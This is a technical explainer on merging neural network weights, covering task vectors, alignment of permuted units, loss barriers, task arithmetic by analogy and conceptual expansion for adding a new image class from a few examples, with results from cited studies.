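# Combining the weights of trained neural networks to produce new behaviour, and the limits of the method

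## Networks, weights and what counts as a new behaviour

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network, without training the result. Engineers mostly use it to bring together skills learned in separate training runs. A more ambitious use is to produce an ability that none of the original networks had, which Guzdial and Riedl (2019), in *Combinets*, illustrated with a pegasus. Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise horses and birds from thousands of photographs, and somebody then discovers a pegasus and takes only a few pictures of it. Those pictures are too few to train an ordinary classifier to recognise the animal or an image generator to draw it. But a pegasus looks like a horse with wings, so networks trained on horses and birds already contain much that is useful for both tasks. The pegasus problem is to build the new classifier or generator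 from parts of those networks and the few pictures.

Guzdial and Riedl also give a more practical example. If someone invented a new traffic sign, self-driving cars would not recognize it reliably until there were enough photographs of it to train on.

### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a calculation divided into layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a table of numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the colours of the pixels and the last holds a score for each class, such as horse or bird. In a language model, the last list holds a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

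Training usually starts from random weights and runs through many examples, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This is called gradient training. Afterwards, what the network can do is determined by its weights and its architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. Two networks with the same architecture differ only in the values of their weights, so their weights can be subtracted or averaged number by number.

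Most language models get their weights in stages. Pre-training comes first and takes the most computation. The network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and so picks up general patterns of language. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes the training of a small model with 3 billion weights. Its pre-training processed 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, and took 24 days on 384 processors. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. SmolLM3's main fine-tuning stage used examples of tasks such as following instructions, using tools and solving problems. It processed about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as many as pre-training.

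The word "mode" comes from statistics. A probability distribution over pictures assigns a likelihood to every possible arrangement of pixels. Nearly all arrangements are noise, and the probability is concentrated in clusters, such as one around pictures of horses and another around pictures of birds. Each cluster is a mode. A generator trained on horses and birds covers two modes, and solving the pegasus problem requires a third, in a region with no training pictures. By extension, a mode can be one kind of behaviour, such as answering in Japanese. The merging literature also uses the word in an unrelated sense. In "mode connectivity", a mode is a whole trained network, pictured as a low point in a landscape of errors. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers mode connectivity at length.

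### Merging two networks

A network whose weights go into a merge is a parent model. Where several parents started from the same pre-trained network, that network is their base model. The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ_A and θ_B stand for all the weights of two parents, then

θ_merged = λ θ_A + (1 − λ) θ_B

The coefficient λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a parent model contributes to the merge. The whole model can share one coefficient, or each layer or even each weight can have its own.

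Many methods work instead with what fine-tuning changed. A parent's task vector is the difference between its weights and those of the base model:

τ_A = θ_A − θ_base

To merge, one adds the task vectors back to the base, each with its own coefficient:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ_A τ_A + λ_B τ_B

When the two coefficients add up to 1, this is the weighted average again. They can have a different sum, and one of them can be negative. For example, *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes subtracting a task vector to make a model lose a skill.

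If a single weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in parent A and 0.40 in parent B, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.20 and −0.10. Averaging the parents equally gives 0.55, so the merged model keeps only 0.05 of the 0.20 increase that fine-tuning gave parent A. Halving parent A's change removes 0.10, and parent B's change in the opposite direction removes another 0.05. Such disturbances between parents are called interference when they make performance worse.

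The parents often differ from the base model only by a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base model's weights and learns a small change to them. The change to an n by m table of weights is the product of two thin tables, one n by r and the other r by m, with r far smaller than n or m (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026, *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and r = 16, that means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. There are two ways to average adapters. One is to average the full changes. The other, which Lotfi and colleagues use, is to average the first thin tables and the second thin tables separately and then multiply the two averages. The results differ because the product of two averages is not the average of the products.

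None of this works on arbitrary pairs of networks. The units in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match, and a layer of only ten units has 3.6 million possible orderings. Two networks trained from different random starts will have settled on unrelated orderings, so averaging them mixes weights that serve different purposes. Song and Zheng attribute the success of merging largely to the shared base model, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and leaves each unit in its old role, so weights in the same position do roughly the same job in every parent. Yang and colleagues warn that even then, plain averaging often performs badly when the tasks interfere.

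### Other ways to combine models, and why people merge

Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), defines merging as combining networks directly in weight space, with no additional training data and "little or no optimization". Allowing a little optimization matters because someone has to choose the coefficients, and a search over them needs a few examples to score the candidates, though it still involves far less optimization than training.

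An ensemble keeps the models separate and averages their outputs. Every model has to run on every question, so ten models need ten times as much computation as one. A router processes each question first, then either sends it to one model or mixes the models' weights afresh for that question. A merged model uses one fixed set of weights for all questions and needs only as much computation to run as a single parent. The remaining alternative is to train one model on all the parents' training data combined.

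Lotfi and colleagues compared the four approaches by their average error on 256 language tasks, using ten LoRA adapters for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights. Each adapter had learned a cluster of related tasks. Routing had the lowest error, followed by ensembling and then merging. Even an ensemble with equal coefficients did better than a single adapter trained on the pooled data.

The main advantage of averaging weights is that it takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run. The merged model is also no bigger than any one of the original models. Averaging is possible without the original models' training data, which are usually unavailable for public models. The Hugging Face website hosts more than a million models, often without their training data.

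Companies also merge models for organisational reasons. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere built a language model of 111 billion weights for business customers. Separate teams fine-tuned six experts from the same instruction-following model, for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual work and general long-text work. Cohere merged the six by weighted average. It then trained six new experts from the merged model by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) and merged those. A final round of ordinary training polished the style. Each team could choose its own data and methods, which would have been hard in a single run because the company tracked some 500 measures of performance.

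The merged model scored on average 1.8% below the experts in their own domains, with the largest drop in code. A little further training at a low learning rate brought many of the measures back to the experts' level or above it. Cohere also tried more elaborate merging methods, including task vectors, and found no significant gain over plain averaging. People searched for the coefficients by hand, helped by brute-force trials of small changes. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved results in that expert's domain, but the damage to other domains was much harder to predict, so each candidate had to be tested in all domains, and evaluation took more work than merging.

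### Retention, combination and creation

Command A can write code and answer questions in Korean, and both abilities came from the models merged to make it. Combining them is useful but hardly a new behaviour. Claims about merged models fall into three groups, which need different evidence.

Retention is the most modest, and means that the merged model keeps a skill one of its parents had. In SmolLM3, training for step-by-step reasoning had damaged the model's handling of long texts. Hugging Face averaged the final versions with an earlier one that still handled long texts well, giving the earlier one a coefficient of only 0.1. This recovered the base model's score on a long-text benchmark for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. *Thomson* (2026) reports a similar repair to a model that had lost some of its general ability after further pre-training on specialised material. Averaging the model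 with its own starting point restored most of that ability. Gentler training (adapters, lower learning rates, shorter runs) also limited the loss, but it weakened the specialised learning about as much. A merged model that keeps skills from several parents, as Command A does, is also an example of retention.

Combination requires more, because a single task has to draw on two skills that come from different parents. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged the base version of Idefics2, which takes in pictures but follows instructions poorly, with a text-only model that follows them well. They merged only the language part and left the image-processing part unchanged. On MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model obeys detailed instructions about a picture, the score rose from 9.8 to 75.9. The version of Idefics2 with ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.4.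 Xu and colleagues chose the coefficients on a fifth of the benchmark's examples and tested on the rest, so the gain does not come from tuning to the test questions.

Some pairs of skills combine less well. When the same team merged in models trained on mathematics, the average gain on picture-based mathematics problems was about one point, and more than 40% of the merged models failed to beat the original. *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results with LLaVA, another model that reads pictures. Merging in a mathematics model with a coefficient of 0.1 raised LLaVA's score on the mathematical part of one benchmark from 25.4 to 28.9, but lowered its score on the general part from 51.7 to 48.7. Following instructions is perhaps the easier case because it is much the same skill with or without a picture, whereas solving a geometry problem from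 a diagram requires seeing and reasoning to work closely together.

The third group is creation, in which the merged model shows a capability that was weak or absent in every parent. It seems more useful to reserve the term for cases where no parent has a skill that the new behaviour needs. Xu and colleagues describe their own results as capabilities that neither parent had, which is reasonable judged by the benchmark alone, since one parent cannot see the picture and the other does not follow instructions. But each of the skills they combined came from a known parent. A higher score is not enough to count as creation either. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model made by averaging two experts equally, which beat both of them on two benchmarks and fell somewhat behind the better one on another, but both parents could already do that kind of work.

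Recognising a pegasus is a borderline case of new behaviour. The trained network already had horse features and bird features, but it had no way to tell a pegasus from a horse standing next to a bird. That ability has to come from recombining the features and from the few new pictures. Guzdial and Riedl's method, conceptual expansion, recognised four of five unseen pegasus pictures after a search guided by ten others. This is encouraging, but five pictures is a very small test.

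Merging can also fail to produce an ability that joint training produces. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied adapters that answer questions about the internal activity of another language model. One parent adapter had learned to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the hidden instructions behind it. They tested whether the adapters could extract a secret word that the examined model had learned to conceal, a task neither parent was trained on. Neither parent scored above 9.5%, and the merges they tried scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, while an adapter trained on both tasks together reached 23.7%. Zhou and Rodolà call a capability superadditive when it is strong after joint training on two tasks but weak after training on either one.

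## Why blended weights can compute something neither parent computes

A network made by averaging two parents' weights can give an answer outside the range of the parents' answers, while an ensemble, which averages their outputs, always stays within that range. The merged network can do this because each blended layer passes its output to the next, so parts of parent A process the results of parts of parent B. This could produce new behaviour, but it can also produce a network that works badly even though both parents work well.

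### Mixed terms

The effect is easiest to see in a network with two layers and no non-linear function between them. Parent A multiplies its input x by a table of weights A1 and then by a table A2, so it computes A2A1x. Parent B computes B2B1x. Averaging the tables layer by layer gives

½(A2 + B2) · ½(A1 + B1) x = ¼ (A2A1 + A2B1 + B2A1 + B2B1) x

The terms A2A1 and B2B1 are the parents' own calculations. A2B1 applies parent A's second layer to the output of parent B's first layer, and B2A1 does the reverse. Neither parent computes these mixed terms, and they do not appear in the average of the parents' outputs, ½(A2A1 + B2B1)x.

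Suppose each table of weights is a single number. Parent A multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 3, and parent B multiplies it by 4 and then by 1. Parent A outputs 6x and parent B outputs 4x, so the average of their outputs is 5x. Averaging their weights gives 3 and 2, so the merged network outputs 6x. The four products of a first weight and a second weight are 6, 12, 2 and 4, which average 6. This merge happens to match parent A, but with a coefficient of 0.75 for parent A, both merged weights become 2.5 and the output is 6.25x, a larger multiple of x than either parent gives.

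In a more extreme example, parent A has the weights 2 and then 0, and parent B has 0 and then 2. Each parent outputs zero for every input, so any ensemble of the two does too. Averaging their weights gives a network with weights 1 and 1, which passes x through unchanged because each parent supplies the nonzero weight the other lacks.

The number of mixed terms grows exponentially with depth. Blending two 32-layer linear networks gives 2³² terms, about 4.3 billion, and only two of them use a single parent's weights throughout. Real networks have non-linear functions between layers, so their output doesn't expand into a sum of such terms, but their later layers still process the blended output of earlier ones. The mixtures aren't guaranteed to be useful, because they combine parts that were never trained together.

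Blending produces less new behaviour when the parents share a base model. Suppose the base model's layers are W1 and W2, and fine-tuning changes them by a1 and a2 in parent A and by b1 and b2 in parent B. Adding both task vectors to the base gives (W2 + a2 + b2)(W1 + a1 + b1). When this is expanded, only a2b1 and b2a1 contain changes from both parents, and each is a product of two small quantities. If fine-tuning changes the weights by about 1%, these terms are roughly 0.01% of the size of the base model's own term, a hundred times smaller than what each parent changed. So the merge does approximately what the base did, plus what each parent added, which makes it fairly safe but leaves little room for anything new. This is only a rough guide, because small effects can build up over many layers.

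### When the units are in a different order

The mixed terms can also cancel everything the parents do. The non-linear function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x), and outputs the first minus the second. For x = 5 that is 5 − 0, and for x = −5 it is 0 − 5, so the network always returns x. The weights into the two hidden units are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out of them.

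Swapping the two hidden units gives a second network, with weights of −1 and 1 going in and −1 and 1 coming out, that still returns x. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

In matrix form, such a reordering replaces one layer's weights W1 by PW1 and the next layer's weights W2 by W2Pᵀ, where P is a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the units and Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The number of equivalent networks is enormous. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. (The observable universe has about 10⁸² atoms.)

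Researchers measure the damage from averaging mismatched networks as a loss barrier. The loss L is the error score that training tries to reduce. One moves in a straight line from the weights of one network to those of the other, and compares the worst loss on the way with the average loss at the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Blending the network above with its swapped copy gives a network that computes (1 − 2λ)²x. A quarter of the way to the copy, the blend returns x/4. Halfway, it returns 0, and from there its output recovers until it equals x again at the copy. Two networks are called "linearly mode connected" when the barrier between them is about zero, where a "mode" is a whole trained network.

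Fine-tuned versions of one base model usually have low loss barriers between them. A bound from Song and Zheng helps explain why. If K is the largest curvature of the loss, an equal average of two parents' weights has a loss that exceeds the parents' average loss by at most K/8 times the squared distance between their weights. Halving the distance cuts this maximum to a quarter. The bound is only useful for parents that are close together, and it doesn't show that averaging distant parents must fail.

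But a common starting point is not enough by itself. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) started with CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising types of land in satellite images, and added all eight task vectors to the original weights. The smallest CLIP model's average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. They then repeated the experiment with random weights as the common starting point. The parents reached 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored only 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

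Pre-training seems to make the difference, probably because it gives the units stable roles before the parents separate. Experiments by Frankle and colleagues, which Crisostomi describes, fit this explanation. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and continued training each on the same data in a different random order. In standard image models, the copies ended up linearly connected if the split came after a short early phase of training. Fine-tuning from a base model is an extreme version of that experiment, with a very long shared phase and a short separate one.

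### Realigning networks that trained separately

If the order of the units is the obstacle, parent B can be reordered to match parent A before averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed several ways to find the right order. One runs the same data through both networks and pairs the units that respond most alike. Another uses no data and searches for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in networks with more than two layers, so this method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The method that needs the most computation learns the order by gradient training to reduce the loss of the averaged network. It gave slightly better results than the others.

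These methods completely removed the barrier between wide ResNets trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much harder set with a thousand classes, the barrier fell by 67%. A barrier also remained between narrow networks, perhaps because the search missed a good ordering or because narrow networks differ in ways that no reordering can fix. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks for which no reordering removes the barrier, though training would not normally produce such a pair.

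Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two networks that had learned from different data. They split a set of photographs from 100 classes so that one network got 80% of the examples for half of the classes and 20% for the rest, and the other network got the reverse. Realignment made the two networks compatible, and the merged network had a lower loss on all the classes together than either parent, but it was not more accurate. An ensemble of the two parents and a single network trained on all the data both did better.

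Even well-matched units have outputs that are only partly correlated, so the average of two outputs varies less than either one, and the signal can fade as it passes through the merged layers. Crisostomi describes a correction called REPAIR, which rescales each merged unit so that the mean and spread of its output match the average of the parents' values. This greatly improves merges of aligned networks.

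Three or more networks are harder to align than two. When networks are aligned pair by pair, mapping A to B, B to C and C back to A does not generally return the original neuron order. Crisostomi's method avoids this by mapping every network to one shared order, and it raised accuracy by up to 20% when merging five networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that *Git Re-Basin* aligns each network with the average of the others, which may be a bad network before alignment. It proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so eight models take three rounds.

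These methods took longer to work on transformers, the architecture behind language models, because reordering is only one of their symmetries. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight-line connections usually fail between raw weights but often appear once all the symmetries, including rotations, are accounted for. The attention layers, which set how much each token draws on the others, have symmetries beyond reordering. Their query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse leaves the product unchanged, so each attention layer has infinitely many equivalent versions.

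Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used this wider set of symmetries to find the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers, and between GPT-2 language models, in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) studies larger models. Simple weight matching did poorly on them, and learned matching did much better but still left a clear barrier. Adjusting both parents, instead of moving one towards the other, gave the lowest barrier of the methods tested. Leaving out the attention symmetries made the barrier considerably higher, especially in the image models.

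Better alignment cannot fix every mismatch. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a low barrier requires two networks to rely on similar features. If one network recognises birds by their shape and the other by the sky behind them, they have few corresponding units to line up.

### How many networks a merge can reach

Even when the parents are compatible, the number of coefficients limits which merged models are possible. With three parents, each with weights θᵢ and a single coefficient λᵢ, the merged weights are λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃. Even if the model has 3 billion weights, all the possible merges lie in a space of at most three dimensions, or two if the coefficients must add up to 1. Giving each of 32 layers its own three coefficients raises the limit from three to 96.

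These limits apply to weights and constrain behaviour less strictly. The output does not change in proportion to the coefficients, so a point on the line between two parents could give 6.25x when the parents gave 6x and 4x. And if the ideal network lies outside the reachable space, a different network with the same behaviour may lie inside it. Still, the reachable space has only 96 dimensions out of 3 billion, which may be one reason why no merge of Zhou and Rodolà's two adapters matched the jointly trained one at extracting the secret word.

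At the other extreme, conceptual expansion gives every weight its own multiplier, called a filter value. A filter value of 3, for example, turns a parent's weight of 0.3 into 0.9. Because some filter value can turn any nonzero weight into any target weight, a single parent is enough to reach almost any network with the same architecture, including unrelated ones. The parents therefore don't restrict the result, and they help only by giving the search a good place to start.

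Finer coefficients allow more blends but make it harder to find a good one. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, compared one shared coefficient with three separate ones when combining three task vectors. Separate coefficients improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but trying all the combinations took about 1,000 evaluations instead of 10. With 96 coefficients and ten settings for each, there would be 10⁹⁶ combinations, so a search could test only a tiny fraction of them. A small search set adds to the difficulty, because many quite different combinations will fit a handful of examples equally well.

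### Arithmetic by analogy

Sometimes an analogy can supply the recipe, and the search only has to set its strength. Photographs of lions indoors are rare, but photographs of lions outdoors and of dogs in both settings are easy to find. Ilharco and colleagues suggest building the missing task vector as

τ(lion indoors) = τ(lion outdoors) + τ(dog indoors) − τ(dog outdoors)

Subtracting the vector for dogs outdoors from the vector for dogs indoors should cancel most of what is specific to dogs and leave roughly the change from outdoors to indoors. Adding this difference to the vector for lions outdoors should then give a model for lions indoors.

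The lions were only an illustration. The actual test used 125 kinds of object that appear both in ImageNet photographs and in a collection of human sketches. The team split these kinds into two halves, which gave four groups, with photographs and sketches of each half. They fine-tuned CLIP models on three of the groups and used the analogy to build a model for the fourth. On average, this raised accuracy on the missing group by 3.4 percentage points over the pre-trained model, about as much as labelling a hundred examples would.

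Nearly all of the gain came when the missing group was sketches. In the smallest model, accuracy on the two sketch groups rose from 71.2% to 78.2% and from 67.7% to 75.8%, while one photograph group did not change and the other gained 0.3 points. CLIP was already good at photographs, so it had less room to improve. Some of the improvement over the pre-trained model may come from general familiarity with sketches rather than from the analogy, because one of the three parents had trained on sketches of other objects.

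One experiment tried to tell positive from negative reviews on one website using labelled reviews only from another. For Yelp, the method took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the corresponding vector for Amazon text. A small T5 language model built this way scored 89.9% on Yelp, against 88.6% for the parent trained on Amazon labels and 91.1% for a model trained on Yelp labels. In the largest model, the gain over the parent was only 0.1 points. The method beat the parent in all six combinations of model and website, but never by more than two points.

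The most dramatic results come from pictures of kings, queens, men and women, 50 of each. The model for kings was built as queen + man − woman. CLIP can already recognize these people, so Ilharco and colleagues gave the new class the uninformative name "something", which made accuracy zero before merging. After merging, the largest model put 100% of the kings in that class, and the smallest put 30%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three parents had learned to label pictures of people as "something", and the only alternatives in the test were the thousand ImageNet classes. A merged model that labelled every picture of a person "something" would have scored 100% even if it could not distinguish kings from queens.

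### When task arithmetic should work

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give an exact condition for adding task vectors without interference, which they call weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and suppose that tasks A and B have no inputs in common. The condition is that

f(x; θ_base + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ_base + λ_Aτ_A) when x belongs to task A

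and likewise for task B, while on all other inputs the merged model behaves exactly like the base model. To measure how far a model departs from this, they count how often the merged model and the relevant parent make different predictions. In CLIP, the disagreement was low for small coefficients and grew once the coefficients passed 1.

Perfect disentanglement is ideal for retaining the parents' abilities, but it prevents the merged model from doing anything new. The model acts like one parent on that parent's inputs and like the base model everywhere else. A picture of a lion indoors belongs to none of the three parents' tasks, so the merged model would treat it just as the base model does. For an analogy to work, the task vectors have to improve the model's output on inputs outside their own tasks.

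Fine-tuning changes a model little, but ordinary merges by task arithmetic still depend on the non-linear part of the network. If the output changed in exact proportion to the weights, adding task vectors would just add up their separate effects on the output, with no mixed terms. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether ordinary merges work this way by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the base weights and applying the same eight task vectors. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. When they instead fine-tuned the linear approximation from the start, the merged model reached 76.5%, and its tasks interfered less with one another.

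*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that, at each layer, the features of a model with two task vectors are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one task vector each. Where this holds, merging weights is close to blending the parents' features layer by layer, so any unexpected behaviour should be small.

Crisostomi's thesis connects task vectors with training steps. If fine-tuning consisted of one step on all of a task's data, the task vector would be that step, and the sum of two task vectors would equal the first step of training on both tasks together. After that step, the two procedures diverge because each step of joint training starts from weights that both tasks have shaped, while each parent adjusts only to its own task. Joint training can therefore develop ways for two skills to work together that neither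 task vector contains.

The source of disentanglement is less certain. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove, for the straight-line approximation, that disentanglement follows if different tasks use entirely separate internal features. Separate features would also make the corresponding columns of weights perpendicular, and in CLIP the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence for separate features, because random columns with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues accept that real tasks often share features, and add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular. The penalty consistently improved the merges.

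*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant theory for new behaviour. It analyses a single-layer, non-linear transformer in which each task is to detect one pattern. Adding two task vectors works if the patterns are unrelated or similar. If the patterns contradict each other, no coefficient is good for both tasks. In an experiment on telling odd coloured digits from even ones, where colour was a misleading clue for one parent or the other, the best merge lost 17 points on one task and 34 on the other.

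A theorem gives conditions under which a merge can handle a task that no parent learned. Suppose the parents' patterns are unrelated to one another, and let λ_i be parent i's coefficient in the merge and γ_i the overlap between its pattern and the new task's. The merge succeeds if the sums of λ_iγ_i and of λ_iγ_i² both exceed 1 by some margin and no coefficient is too large. With a single parent and an overlap of 0.5, this requires a coefficient of more than 4. With an overlap of 0.1, it requires more than 100, which is likely to break the limit on the coefficient's size. The theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary, but it suggests that a merge can handle a new task only when the task is fairly close to what some parent already does.

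Li and colleagues also tried this on coloured digits. In parent A's data 85% of the odd digits were red, in parent B's 5%, and in the target task 90%, with the proportions reversed for even digits. Parent A scored 88.1% on the target and parent B 45.1%. A merge with coefficients of 1.2 for parent A and −0.6 for parent B scored 91.7%, while a model fine-tuned on the target scored 92.2%. The merge's score is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of 676 combinations, all scored on the target task. The target was also only a stronger version of parent A's task, and the best merge moved further in parent A's direction and away from parent B's.

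## Conceptual expansion: adding a class to an image classifier from a few examples

Conceptual expansion adds a class to a trained image classifier by building the new class's weights from weights the network already has. Guzdial and Riedl developed it for neural networks in 2018. They used ten pictures of foxes to guide the search for new weights, and the expanded network recognised 28% of the foxes in a test. A network given ordinary training on the same ten pictures recognised none. The expanded network also started to mistake some other pictures for foxes. With hundreds of pictures of a new class, ordinary training sometimes did much better than conceptual expansion.

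### Where the idea came from

The method grew out of research on creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) explains them more fully. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

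Boden thinks a computer can easily combine ideas, because it only has to pick two and put them side by side, but that hardly any of the results are worth having. A good combination needs some intelligible link between its parts, so the computer needs a lot of knowledge and a way to judge what it has made. Boden's best example was JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"). Even for such simple jokes, JAPE needed a network of more than 30,000 items linked by meaning, sound and spelling.

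Conceptual expansion combines knowledge from the trained network and uses the few new pictures to evaluate the combinations. In the version of their paper published in the *Proceedings of the 10th International Conference on Computational Creativity* (2019), Guzdial and Riedl place the method between Boden's combinational and exploratory forms of creativity. The formula defines a space of possible combinations, and a search explores it.

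Earlier programs for combining concepts mostly followed a theory called conceptual blending, which *Conceptual Game Expansion* (Guzdial and Riedl, 2020) traces to Fauconnier and Turner. The theory has four "spaces": two for the original concepts, one for what they have in common, and one for the blend. Blending "house" and "boat", for example, can give "houseboat". A related technique, the amalgam, chooses between matching features instead of joining them, so a red French car and an old German car can give an old red French car or an old red German car.

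These programs generally needed a person to write symbolic descriptions, and they used general rules to choose one correct combination. A neural network's weights are unlabelled numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combination is correct. Conceptual expansion therefore allows any number of ingredients in any proportions and chooses among the results by testing them on data.

Guzdial and Riedl also used the approach on video games. *Combinatorial Creativity for Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning* combined trained models of game levels into new models without new training data. *Conceptual Game Expansion* combined what a program had learned from videos of *Super Mario Bros.*, *Mega Man* and *Kirby's Adventure* into new playable games. Players could not distinguish these games from human-designed ones by how challenging they were.

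### The formula

A conceptual expansion is a sum of existing weights, each multiplied by a filter:

CE(F, A) = a1 ∗ f1 + a2 ∗ f2 + … + an ∗ fn

F is the set f1 to fn, where each f is a table or list of weights from a trained network, such as all the weights that produce the score for "horse". A is the set of filters, each with the same shape as the weights it goes with. The sign ∗ means multiplying element by element, so every weight has its own filter value.

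With a single coefficient for each f, the new class could only be a weighted sum of whole old classes, but filters can select parts of them. In one of Guzdial and Riedl's illustrations, the filters contain only zeros and ones, so the new class takes half its weights from one old class and half from another.

The formula applies to every table of weights in the network. At the start, most tables have a single term, their original weights with a filter of ones, which leaves them unchanged. Only the last layer gets new weights, for the extra class. In the classifier experiments, all the f's came from one parent model, so these networks recombine parts of that model. The formula applies equally to several parents, and Guzdial and Riedl used five when they applied it to image generators.

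### The starting filters

The parent in these experiments was CifarNet, a small classifier with two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the picture, followed by three ordinary layers. Guzdial and Riedl trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

To set the starting filters, the method runs the few new pictures through the old classifier and counts how many fall into each class. The classifier has no class for a pegasus, so it assigns each picture to one of its ten existing classes. Suppose it classifies two of four pegasus pictures as horses and the other two as birds. The new class then starts as half the weights for "horse" plus half the weights for "bird", with every number in both filters set to 0.5. The user doesn't have to specify which existing classes a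 pegasus resembles.

A small invented example shows what these filters do. Suppose the last layer receives only three numbers, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether the picture contains hooves, wings and a beak. The weights on them are (4, −2, −2) for "horse" and (−2, 4, 4) for "bird". The starting weights for "pegasus" are

0.5 × (4, −2, −2) + 0.5 × (−2, 4, 4) = (1, 1, 1)

A picture of a pegasus has hooves and wings but no beak, so it scores 2 for "pegasus". Unfortunately, it also scores 2 for "horse" and 2 for "bird".

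This is a general problem with the starting filters. The proportions add up to 1, and the last layer adds up weighted inputs, so the score for the new class is always an average of the scores for the old classes that went into it. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so the new class can at best tie, and the starting network will practically never answer "pegasus", however well the proportions describe the animal. The count of answers only provides a starting point, and the search has to change the filters so that the new class can score highest.

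### The search

The search changes the network at random and keeps whatever helps. Each attempt makes one of four kinds of change:

- alter one number in one filter;
- replace all the numbers in one filter;
- replace one f with another, chosen at random from the existing weights;
- add another f, with a random filter, to one of the sums.

If the changed network scores better than the best one so far, the search continues from there. Otherwise, it drops the change and tries another. The search ends after ten failures in a row. Programmers call this a greedy search because it never accepts a step that worsens the score, even temporarily.

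In the example, one change of the first kind is enough. Raising the hooves number in the horse filter from 0.5 to 1 changes the pegasus weights from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 1), with these results:

| Picture | Horse score | Bird score | Pegasus score at start | Pegasus score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bird | −4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pegasus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Horse beside a bird | 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

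The network now recognises the pegasus and still gives the right answer for the horse and the bird. It also doesn't mistake a horse beside a bird for a pegasus, because the beak raises the bird score to 6. But the margins are narrow. If the search had raised the same number to 1.5, the pegasus weights would be (5, 1, 1), and every ordinary horse would score 5 for "pegasus" and 4 for "horse".

The choice of score therefore matters a great deal. Guzdial and Riedl leave it open and give accuracy at recognising pegasi as an example. Using that accuracy alone would be risky, since a network that called every picture a pegasus would get a perfect score. Accuracy is also coarse. With ten pictures it can take only eleven values, so a change that brings the network closer to a right answer without reaching it doesn't improve the score, and the search discards the change.

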